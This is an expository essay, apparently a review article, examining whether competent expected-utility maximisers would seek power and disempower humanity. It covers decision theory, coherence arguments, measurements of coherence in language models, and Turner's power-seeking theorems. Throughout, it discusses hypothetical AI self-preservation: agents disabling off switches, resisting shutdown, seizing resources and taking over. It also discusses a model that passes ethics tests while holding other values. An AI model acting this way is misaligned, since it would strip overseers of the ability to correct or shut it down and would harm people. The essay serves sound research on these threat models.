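# Expected-utility maximisation and catastrophic misalignment: are most objectives safe when competently pursued?

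## The argument and the terms it uses

A long-standing worry about advanced artificial intelligence is that a system could be very good at pursuing an objective its developers did not quite intend. The argument, in outline, is that a very capable agent maximising almost any objective about how the world turns out would have reason to gain control over the world, and that this would harm people. The feared outcome is a catastrophe, meaning the permanent disempowerment of humanity or harm on a comparable scale, including extinction. An incompetent system with a wrong objective does little damage, but the same objective becomes more dangerous as the system gets better at pursuing it.

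The vocabulary comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, which economists and philosophers worked out with people in mind.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a way things can turn out, such as a final state of the world. An agent can seldom pick an outcome directly. It picks an action, which may lead to several outcomes with different probabilities. Decision theorists call the probability distribution over those outcomes a lottery. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of these numbers weighted by probability. Saying that an agent "prefers" one lottery to another means only that it picks the first when it could have had the second, and implies nothing about feelings.

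A delivery robot carrying 100 parcels has three possible outcomes: all 100 arrive (utility 10), 60 arrive (utility 7), or none do (utility 0). If it takes the motorway, there is a 0.8 chance that everything arrives and a 0.2 chance that nothing does. If it takes the back road, 60 parcels are certain to arrive. The motorway's expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, against 7 for the back road, so an expected-utility maximiser takes the motorway. If the utility of 60 parcels were 9 instead of 7, it would take the back road. The roads and the robot's skill are the same in both cases. Skill at maximising means choosing well according to the utility function, which can assign any numbers to the outcomes.

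Over a longer stretch the agent chooses a policy, a rule that fixes what it does in every situation it may meet. The environment turns each policy into a lottery over outcomes, so the comparison works as before. For a policy π,

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calls an objective consequentialist if it scores only the outcome, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves, as when developers train a system to imitate what people did. Pursuing an objective competently means choosing the policy that scores best on it, or nearly best, with accurate knowledge of the environment.

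Whoever builds the model decides how much an "outcome" includes. It can be a count of parcels or the final state of the world. In Marklund and colleagues' coding-agent example, it is the whole future sequence of prompts, data and logs. Some of the best-known results change when outcomes are whole histories.

### The five steps

The argument runs as follows.

1. A highly competent agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser.
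2. Its utility function is about outcomes.
3. Most utility functions over outcomes favour gaining and keeping control.
4. In our world, that control comes at people's expense.
5. The objective that developers end up instilling is not one of the exceptions.

A chess robot whose utility is the number of games it wins shows how the early steps fit together. If it keeps running it will win 100 games, but there is a 30 per cent chance that the staff switch it off before the first one. Disabling the switch would use up time worth five games. Leaving the switch alone has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 = 70, and disabling it has 95. The robot therefore does better by disabling it, even though its utility function includes neither survival nor the staff. The arithmetic is the same if its utility counts proofs or postage stamps instead, which is the intuition behind step 3. The comparison reverses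 for a robot whose utility drops with every game it plays, and step 5 has to deal with such exceptions.

The steps need different kinds of evidence. Step 3 is a claim about a space of functions, and mathematicians have proved theorems about when keeping options open helps to maximise such functions. Step 4 depends on facts about the world, since a robot that disables a switch in an abandoned building may harm nobody. Step 5 is about what machine learning produces in practice.

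The five steps also leave out several premises of a longer version of the argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. As Thorstad (2026) restates them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, these premises are that by 2070 it will be possible and affordable to build powerful, agentic systems, that there will be strong incentives to build them, and that their power-seeking will scale to the full disempowerment of humanity. The five steps expand the middle of Carlsmith's argument, where he claims that aligned systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy, and that some of the misaligned ones will seek power over people. Someone could accept all five steps and still doubt that any system will be capable enough to succeed.

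### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky and Soares

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the argument its modern form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argued that giving an AI system harmless goals is not enough to make it harmless. He claimed that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

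The chess robot is his example. In a ten-minute talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he argued for step 1 from self-improvement. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself has reason to remove any inconsistency that could make it lose resources for nothing, and according to the expected utility theorem, the limit of that process is a maximiser. He then moved quickly through steps 3 and 4. Space, time, matter and free energy help with almost all goals, and the agent has no prior concern about whom it hurts in getting them. "Almost all" is an appeal to intuition at this stage, because the talk neither defines a set of goals nor counts how many of them these resources help.

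Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, divided the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. The instrumental convergence thesis is that attaining certain instrumental values raises the chances of an agent's goal being realised "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He disliked the word "drive" for these values because nobody has a drive to file a tax return, even though filing one serves most people's ends.

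Bostrom also relied less on the pressure towards consistency. He wrote that an agent loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs if it does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker. His case rests on what is useful to an agent with goals, and it can look strong even when those goals are modest. An expected-utility maximiser that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep spending resources checking that there really are 32, because each check adds some expected utility, though less than the one before.

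Bostrom said that this works only if the agent can gain the extra resources without losing anything that matters to it, and if no other action has a higher expected utility. His firmest claims concern what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. An agent that can't expand easily, or that competes with others of similar power, may find that it does better by not acquiring more. His conclusion is also conditional. A superintelligence whose only final goal is calculating the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as cooperation yields the most digits, but would turn on them once it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

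Thorstad finds an unstated inference in Bostrom's statement, from the claim that power would help an agent realise its goals (Goal Realization) to the claim that agents are likely to pursue power (Goal Pursuit). The argument requires a still stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

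Steps 1 and 2 are meant to close this gap between what is useful to an agent and what it pursues. A true maximiser of outcomes forgoes something useful only because of drawbacks that its own utility function counts. If that function gives enough weight to other people's welfare, the agent holds back, and it is one of the exceptions that step 5 denies. The bank-robbery example is therefore best read as a challenge to step 5 if the agent is a true maximiser, and to step 1 if it is not. Either way, Thorstad is right that a reason to want some more power is not yet a reason to want all of it.

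In 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, presented the argument to general readers in a book. Its thesis, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. MIRI's essay *The Problem*, which the two wrote with colleagues and published the same year, explains the reasoning more briefly.

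The essay reaches something like step 1 without Omohundro's theorem. In MIRI's view, solving problems over a long horizon is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, because a system that finishes a long task in a surprising world has to keep steering back towards its target whenever something blocks the way. This establishes persistence, but less clearly a single utility function with probabilities attached. For step 4, the essay points out that a machine could use the air, water and sunlight that people live on for other things, that people might build a rival system, and that very rapid industrial growth would produce waste heat. The book's online supplement adds, in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, that happy and free people are almost never the most efficient way to get anything else.

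### Why indifference is enough

The argument does not assume that the machine hates anyone. MIRI compares people to the crabgrass on a construction site, which the builders do not dislike. A utility function is indifferent to people if it assigns the same number to outcomes that differ only in how people fare. The pi-calculating agent would therefore rank a world with no people, where it computes a trillion and one digits, above a world where people flourish and it computes one digit fewer.

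A little concern for people may not be enough either. Suppose the agent gets 50 points for leaving people in control, on top of one point per trillion digits. If taking over would gain it 30 trillion digits, it leaves people alone. If it becomes more capable and a takeover would gain it 80 trillion, it takes over, even though its utility function hasn't changed. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for cases like this, where achievable progress on some goal outweighs the disvalue of disempowering humanity. An agent whose digits could never be worth more than 50 points in total would not behave this way, so the shape of the utility function matters as well as what it includes.

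The argument does not assume that machines are malicious, so the objection that they have no reason to be hostile does not refute it. But this does not show that harm will follow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that whether resources or continued operation have instrumental value depends on the system and the constraints it operates under.

### Most objectives, out of which set?

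The word "most" in step 3 means nothing until someone specifies which objectives to count and how much weight to give each one. Simple counting gives no answer, because infinitely many utility functions favour control and infinitely many do not.

Even in a small finite case, the share of objectives that favour staying on depends on how outcomes are described and how objectives are weighted. Suppose a machine can be off for good, or can stay on and then bring about A, B or C as it chooses. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes without ties. "Off" comes first in 6 of them, so if every ranking gets equal weight, staying on is best under three quarters of them. If A, B and C are merged into a single outcome, "on", only two rankings remain and the share falls to one half. Alternatively, suppose all 24 rankings are kept, but the developers try to put "off" at the top and succeed nine times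 in ten. If rankings are weighted by how likely the developers are to build them, those that put "off" first get 90 per cent of the weight.

At least three different sets turn up in the literature under the one phrase.

One set that "most objectives" could refer to is the set of all possible objectives, with one drawn at random. The philosopher Gallow tests instrumental convergence this way, by considering an agent with randomly selected desires. Marklund and colleagues describe an uninformed reward function, which carries no information about the environment or what the designer wants. Their example is a randomly initialised neural network that turns camera images into scores. They contrast maximising such a function with acting randomly. A robot whose actions come from an untrained network falls over and lies there, whereas a superintelligent robot that maximises an untrained network's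 scores would rearrange the world into whatever scores best, which may look nothing like the world we know. MIRI's remark that "most possible goals an ASI could exhibit would be very bad for us" (ASI is artificial superintelligence) is most naturally read as being about this set too, and the essay goes on to compare goals to lottery tickets.

Developers try to convey what people want, so the objective they write down or fit to human judgements is a proxy for it, not a random choice. Whether most such proxies are safe depends on how often what they leave out matters once an agent pursues hard what they include. Thorstad quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials. That objective is far from random, but it leaves out nearly everything else people want.

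The remaining set consists of the objectives that training produces, weighted by how likely each one is. These may differ from both a random draw and the proxy the developers chose. MIRI expects unpredictable stand-ins for the training target and cites evolution as the precedent, since natural selection favoured reproductive success and produced creatures with a taste for sugar and fat. Thorstad cites a small-scale case in which an agent trained to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that the pattern extends to systems trained on most of what people have written. He put Russell's cancer scenario to GPT-4o, which he says was far from the best model available, and it refused to infect anyone and gave sensible moral reasons.

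MIRI replies to evidence of that kind that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values being tested. The objection is fair but limited. A model's answers show what it can represent, and are weaker evidence about what it would maximise if it maximised anything. But they do count against treating the trained objective as a random draw. In 2012 Bostrom suggested that a superintelligence that calculates pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. The answers also make that suggestion less obvious than it was when people naturally pictured an engineer writing out a goal by hand.

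A proof about randomly drawn objectives therefore supports only step 3. To extend the argument to a trained system, a proponent has to show either that training resembles the random draw in the relevant respects or, as MIRI tries to do, that what training selects is dangerous for other reasons.

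## Why a competent agent is expected to maximise expected utility

Step 1 relies on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. They showed that an agent's choices between lotteries match those of an expected-utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms.

### The four axioms and the theorem

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
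- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then a gamble between X and Z is better than Y when X is likely enough, and worse than Y when Z is likely enough.
- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it still prefers X to Y when there is a fixed chance that it will get some third thing instead of whichever it picks.

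The theorem reduces a very large set of choices to a few numbers. For the delivery robot, we can set the utility of 100 parcels at 10 and of no parcels at 0. If the robot is indifferent between 60 parcels for certain and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of 100 and a 0.3 chance of none, then 60 parcels must have a utility of 7. That one number determines how the robot ranks all of the infinitely many lotteries over these three outcomes.

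The axioms do not restrict what the utilities are, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent will satisfy the axioms. Proponents of step 1 usually use the money-pump argument to support that expectation.

### The money pump

Suppose an agent prefers bananas to apples, cherries to bananas, and apples to cherries, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and pays a penny for a banana, a penny for a cherry, and a penny to get an apple back. It now has what it started with and is three cents poorer. After 100 rounds it has lost three dollars. No utility function fits these preferences, because the apple would need a higher utility than the cherry, the cherry a higher utility than the banana, and the banana a higher utility than the apple.

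Yudkowsky generalised from a cycle of this kind in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He argued that an agent whose choices fit no utility function must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy would leave it better off in a way it cares about and no worse off in any other. In one of his examples, a hospital administrator cares only about saving lives. If he pays $1 million for one liver transplant and turns down ten dialysis machines that each cost $100,000 and save three lives, he saves one person when the same money could have saved 30. To avoid such waste, he has to spend as if a life had a consistent price, even if he finds that idea repugnant.

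Yudkowsky illustrated the independence axiom with a version of the Allais paradox, an experiment on human choice. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. But the second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, so an expected-utility maximiser would choose the same way in both. Yudkowsky imagined a switch that selects the gamble. Before the toss, a person with these preferences pays a penny to set the switch to the $5 million gamble. If the toss goes well, they pay another penny to switch back to the $1 million, which is now certain.

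Yudkowsky acknowledged that these demonstrations are intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, and that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation. He added that a machine much cleverer than people might still look coherent to us, because we could not spot its mistakes.

The simple pumps also rely on an agent that considers each offer without anticipating later ones. If the fruit trader knew that exactly three offers were coming, it would refuse the second, because accepting would lead it back to an apple and it prefers the banana it holds. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson therefore set a stricter test, in which the agent must end up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what decisions it would face. He aimed to show what rationality requires, whereas Step 1 needs a prediction about what machines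 will do.

### Preferences with gaps

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that nobody has proved the general claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains no claim about losses. Dutch book arguments, which show how a bookmaker can make a guaranteed profit from someone whose probabilities are inconsistent, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky named as the real argument, does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Thornley also finds that Omohundro's original 2007 derivation overlooked completeness.

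Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even if it always chooses something when it has to. An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways, which we can distinguish by adding a small bonus to one option. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't decide between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to decide when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap. Utilities can't represent it, because the album's utility would have to equal both the utility of the egg with the dollar and the lower utility of the egg alone.

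A money pump for such an agent has three options: the egg with a dollar, the egg alone, and the album. The agent can keep the egg and the dollar, or give them up for a choice between the album and the egg alone. Its preferences allow it to give them up and then pick the egg alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, an agent that has turned down the egg with the dollar can't take the egg alone, so it takes the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg alone to the album.

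Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. An agent without that foresight could still lose the dollar, but Thornley would attribute the loss to its ignorance, not to the gap. He has since proposed building gaps into AI systems so that the systems do not resist shutdown.

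A commenter on Thornley's essay replied with a small theorem: if an agent has a price for every possible swap and nobody can use it as a money pump, its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley accepted the proof. But an agent whose preferences contain no cycles need not maximise expected utility, and the commenter acknowledged that having a price for every swap already assumes completeness. The commenter also agreed that coherence theorems alone can't establish the risk from AI, and that one has to argue separately that a system will have goals at all.

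Another reply is that gaps may make no difference to an observer. Adam Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, suspects in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) that the pump for completeness succeeds if the aim is only to model how a system behaves. On a single run, Thornley's agent looks like a maximiser that values the album at least as highly as the egg with the dollar. Over several runs, its choices can differ from a maximiser's. If it can choose only between the album and the egg without the dollar, it may take the egg. In the three-option sequence, it may give up the egg with the dollar and finish with the album. No utility function over the three prizes is consistent with both choices, because the agent always takes the egg with the dollar over the egg alone.

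So Thornley is right that avoiding sure losses does not require complete preferences, but this removes less of the danger than one might expect. A chess robot with a preferential gap between games won with White and games won with Black is not an expected-utility maximiser, but it would still prefer to disable its off switch if that let it win more games with both colours.

### From avoiding losses to maximising

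Bales thinks the argument fails even if completeness can be defended, because there is no money pump against agents that violate continuity, only something close to one. Such an agent may refuse to run any risk of a terrible outcome, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a 10 per cent risk, and also to remove a 0.01 per cent risk. The payment is not a certain loss, because the agent gets a reduction in risk for its penny, though it may look excessive. Bales points out that a system which assigns infinite disvalue to infinitely many people suffering would behave like this.

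Bales also doubts that developers or competition will produce systems that can't be money-pumped. Like Bostrom, he notes that inconsistency does little harm unless somebody is in a position to exploit it, or events happen to produce the same losing sequence. An adversary can also exploit a system by lying to it or using better information, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against either. Effort put into consistency could instead make the system better at something else, and the full calculation is intractable for a detailed model of the world. Bales notes that company boards survive in fiercely competitive markets even though they decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles even when every member's preferences are consistent.

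One of his points bears directly on Omohundro's claim that a self-improving system will remove its own inconsistencies. Suppose the fruit trader breaks the cycle by designing a successor that prefers cherries to apples. The successor will pay to swap an apple for a cherry, which makes things worse by the original's preferences, since it prefers apples to cherries. The original therefore has a reason to fix the cycle and also a reason to leave it alone.

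Bales's remaining objection, which Rohin Shah and others made before him, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function if outcomes are described in enough detail. The fruit trader, for example, might value a banana at one o'clock, a cherry at two and an apple at three.

The AI researcher Katja Grace answers this objection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She says the preferences that actually produce a system's behaviour can put it in conflict with itself, even if an outsider can describe that behaviour as coherent. In her example, an assistant agrees to buy a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence, but if it wants a good membership and money in the bank, it is paying $6 for a membership no better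 than the one it could have had for $5, and it has a reason to change.

Grace describes three ways this pressure could act: the agent may reform itself, its makers may reform it, or more coherent agents may outcompete it. She expects a reformed agent to resemble the old one but waste less. If it used to accept anything between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one, it will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and is unlikely to start wanting some elaborate sequence of purchases. By wasting less, the agent pushes harder towards whatever it was already pursuing.

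Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Grace, lists four necessary conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must be able to detect the inconsistency, the likely losses must be large enough to matter, it must want to avoid them, and it must be able to change its own preferences. Grace acknowledges that the pressure may often be too weak to matter, and notes that people are still inconsistent about the Allais gambles after hundreds of thousands of years. An AI system may be easier to modify than a person, so human behaviour is only a rough guide.

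Grace and Bales reach similar conclusions. Bales accepts that avoiding exploitation will push advanced systems towards approximating expected-utility maximisers, particularly in situations they often meet. That is much weaker than step 1. Systems might also become powerful in some other way. *Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers economies as a possible example. People who care about a particular event spend money preparing for it and have less influence if it doesn't happen, so the preferences of the economy as a whole in that case depend on how likely the event was. This violates the independence axiom, yet economies keep getting better at producing things. The post does not present this as reassuring, since a powerful mind of some other kind might kill people too.

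### How coherent are language models?

Researchers have also tried to measure coherence in existing systems. The best-known attempt is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. They asked each question with the options in both orders, since models can favour whichever comes first, and then fitted a utility function to the answers.

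Their statistical model gives each outcome a mean utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 2 and 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, whereas random answers would produce cycles in 25 per cent. The value that larger models placed on a lottery also came closer to the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues then asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time. This is some evidence that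 the utilities carry over to free answers, but a maximiser with those utilities would name that option every time.

One finding by Mazeika and colleagues counts against coherence. They asked GPT-4o to choose between $1,000 now and a larger sum later, and its answers fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight on future money falls steeply at first and then more slowly. They took this as a sign that models care about the long term, but economists know that hyperbolic discounting can make preferences reverse over time. Suppose an agent values a sum by dividing it by one plus the number of months it has to wait. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, which is worth $750 to it today. When both dates are a year further off, it prefers the $1,500, but it will switch to the $1,000 as the dates approach.

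Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, dispute the claim that coherent values emerge with scale. They argue that one can fit a utility function to almost any set of choices after the fact, so a better test is whether preferences extend to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika's list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions of each, making seven-step "ladders" from worst to best. They kept 100 ladders after people and another model checked them, then compared every step with the same 30 statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should never become less likely to choose a ladder's outcome over a given statement as the outcome gets better.

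Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5 per cent of the curves passed on average. The models could identify the better step, picking the higher one about 97 per cent of the time in direct comparisons. The table gives the pass rates for the models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both with and without reasoning (working through the question before answering).

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
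|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Within the GPT-5.4 family, the middle-sized model was the most coherent. Reasoning improved coherence at all three sizes but reduced it in GLM-4.5. Coherence also varied by subject. With reasoning on, 89 per cent of curves about life and species passed, compared with 39 per cent of those about personal freedom.

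The test is strict, because a single small dip anywhere in the seven steps fails the whole curve, even though most curves rose overall. It can also be too lenient, because a flat curve passes. Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its choices barely changed from one step to the next, which may reflect indifference to the changes as much as consistent values. The results suggest that these models do tend to prefer some outcomes over others, but that a single fixed set of utilities describes them only roughly.

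Even a perfect fit would not show that a model acts on its stated preferences. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) offered models outcomes that the models had ranked highly as rewards for good work on realistic tasks. They concluded that coherent answers in choice tests are not evidence that the preferences motivate a model elsewhere. An offer made in a prompt is an imperfect test, since a maximiser that did not believe it would receive the reward would have no reason to work harder.

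## Why most utility functions over outcomes favour keeping options open

The case for step 3 starts with the earlier tree, where a machine either shuts off for good or stays on and chooses between A, B and C. Staying on is best under 18 of the 24 ways of assigning four different utilities to the four final states.

The ratio is three to one because each assignment that makes "off" best can be turned into three that make staying on best, by swapping the utility of "off" with that of A, B or C. These swaps never produce the same assignment twice, so the six assignments that favour "off" yield 18 that favour "on". The ratio is the same for any four distinct utilities, whether they are 10, 6, 3 and 0 or 1,000, 2, 1 and 0. The set of all relabelled versions of a utility function is called its orbit.

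### Power, symmetry and patience

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of counting into theorems about Markov decision processes. In these models, an agent moves between a finite number of states, its actions determine the probabilities of where it goes next, and its reward depends on its current state. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets the agent's patience, with a reward t steps away multiplied by γ^t. An optimal policy achieves the highest expected total discounted reward.

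They define the power of a state s as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. In the four-state tree, suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and that the final states last forever. "Off" has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. The state after "on" has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers.

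The definition of power in this sense does not guarantee that agents will seek it. In a counterexample from Turner and colleagues, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal for two thirds of reward functions. This can happen because power measures how well the agent does on average, while the theorems are about how many objectives make a move optimal.

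The theorems need a symmetry in the environment. After some states swap labels, everything the agent can do after one action must match something it can do after the other. In the tree, swapping "off" with A is enough. The agent must also be able to choose between the extra outcomes. Suppose instead that if the machine stays on, chance picks A, B or C with equal probability. With utilities of 10, 6, 3 and 0, staying on is best in only 12 of the 24 assignments. With 10, 9, 8 and 0, "off" is best in 18 of them, because staying on usually carries a one-in-three chance of the outcome worth 0.

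Patience matters because the larger set of options may take time to reach. Suppose "off" gives a reward of 6 per step, while "on" gives nothing for one step and then 10 per step. As a weighted average per step, "off" is worth 6 and "on" is worth 10γ, where γ is the discount factor. An agent with γ = 0.5 switches off, and one with γ = 0.9 stays on. At γ = 1 only the long-run average counts, so the theorem compares only the states or cycles the agent could end up in, which makes the symmetry easier to satisfy. Designers often model shutdown as a single state with no exit, and most reward functions make some other ending better. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where one direction leads straight to a ghost and the others keep thousands of long-run patterns within reach. Most ways of rewarding those patterns favour avoiding the ghost, including ones that look nothing like the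 game's real score.

The same tendency can be harmless. A robot crossing a room with a vase in it will tend not to break the vase straight away, since breaking it would remove options.

In these theorems, "most" means only that, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one, leaving ties aside. Equal numbers would satisfy this, but the authors also prove that the reverse inequality fails when the larger set offers something extra that could be strictly best. This definition resembles what *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) calls weak convergence, where a random agent is at least as likely to take an option as its alternative. The authors also give every member of an orbit equal weight, though they acknowledge that developers may be more likely to specify some members than others.

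The proofs cover optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power. They only conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

### From utility functions to preferences

Turner has since shown that the count also applies to the agents in step 1, whose preferences between lotteries obey the four axioms. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, each such set of preferences corresponds to a utility function that is unique except for its zero and unit, and the choice of these never affects which action is best. Relabelling the outcomes in the preferences relabels them in the utility function too.

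For example, a machine that assigns 10 to "off", 6 to A, 3 to B and 0 to C prefers getting A for certain to a coin toss between "off" and C, which is worth 5. If "off" and A swap utilities, it prefers "off" for certain to a coin toss between A and C. The new preferences also obey the axioms. The 24 utility functions therefore represent 24 different sets of preferences, and 18 of these favour staying on.

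This lets us use the axioms to make some predictions, which we couldn't do in the previous section. If we know only that a machine's preferences over these four states obey the axioms, and have no reason to expect one labelling over another, we should put the odds that it stays on at three to one. The odds can change if we count each whole history of actions and observations as a separate outcome.

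### Agents that fall short of the optimum

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the counting argument does not require optimal policies, so it may apply to trained systems, none of which is a perfect optimiser. The argument requires a decision procedure that is retargetable, meaning that someone could redirect it from one set of outcomes to another by changing its settings.

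Suppose a procedure takes a setting θ, such as a utility function, and produces an outcome in set X or set Y with probabilities that depend on θ. The procedure is n-retargetable from X to Y if every θ that makes X more likely than Y has n rearrangements that make Y more likely than X, with all the rearranged settings allowed and distinct. Turner and Tadepalli prove that every orbit then contains at least n times as many settings that favour Y as settings that favour X. Earlier theorems left the size of this majority open. In the four-state tree, n is 3 because "off" can be swapped with A, B or C.

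Suppose the machine reaches the final state with the highest utility only 70 per cent of the time, and lands in each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. If "off" has the highest utility, the machine ends up off with probability 0.7. Otherwise, it stays on with probability 0.9. "Off" has the highest utility in six of the 24 assignments, so the assignments under which the machine will probably stay on still outnumber the rest by three to one. The theorem does not apply to a machine that switches itself off regardless of its utility function, because such a machine is not retargetable.

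The result depends on whether one rearranges rewards over actions or over outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli use the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that every action except "down" kills the player. If rewards attach to the first action alone, four times as many arrangements favour some other action as favour "down". If rewards attach to where the player ends up, most arrangements favour "down". The two counts can therefore give opposite predictions about the same move, and only the count over outcomes supports the worry about power-seeking.

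The more competent a learning algorithm is, the more its users can change what it does by changing its rewards. DQN, an algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the first room of the game, so no choice of rewards will send it elsewhere. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores far more of the game, so its users can direct it to many more places. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that impressive algorithms are often impressive because they can be redirected in this way. They think the agents of 2022 failed to resist shutdown because they could not learn such complicated sequences of actions, rather than because their objectives gave them no reason to resist.

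### Objectives built from features

Developers rarely give every state of the world its own unrelated score. They are more likely to reward a few features, such as tasks completed or items collected, and the choice of features can greatly change how many utility functions favour keeping options open.

Turner and Tadepalli consider a reward that adds up fixed values for the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds at the end of an episode. Rearranging this reward means swapping the items' values. The first room contains a key, and an agent that can explore three more rooms can also find a sword. If some set of positive values keeps the agent in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping the two values makes the agent leave to fetch the sword. So at least as many arrangements lead the agent to leave as to stay. This guarantee is much weaker than the one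 for arbitrary rewards on the final screen, where the ratio of arrangements that favour leaving to those that favour staying is roughly the number of screens outside the room divided by the number inside.

The four-state tree shows how much the choice of features can change the share of utility functions that favour staying on. Suppose utility is energy use multiplied by some weight, and the machine uses no energy when off and 1, 2 and 3 units in A, B and C respectively. Staying on is then better than switching off only if the weight is positive. If positive and negative weights are equally likely, the share that favours staying on drops from three quarters to one half. If utility is instead the number of paperclips multiplied by a positive weight, and the machine makes paperclips only when it is on, staying on is always best. Most of the objectives that worry proponents of step 3 are like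 the paperclip one. The argument that they favour staying on rests less on the number of possible endings than on the machine's need to keep running to produce more of almost anything.

### Gallow's random agent

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants the argument its most favourable assumption, that an agent's desires are drawn at random. His superintelligent agent, Sia, has desires that assign a score to each possible world, or complete way things could turn out. Before the draw, every world has the same expected score, high and low scores are equally likely, and learning one world's score reveals nothing about the others.

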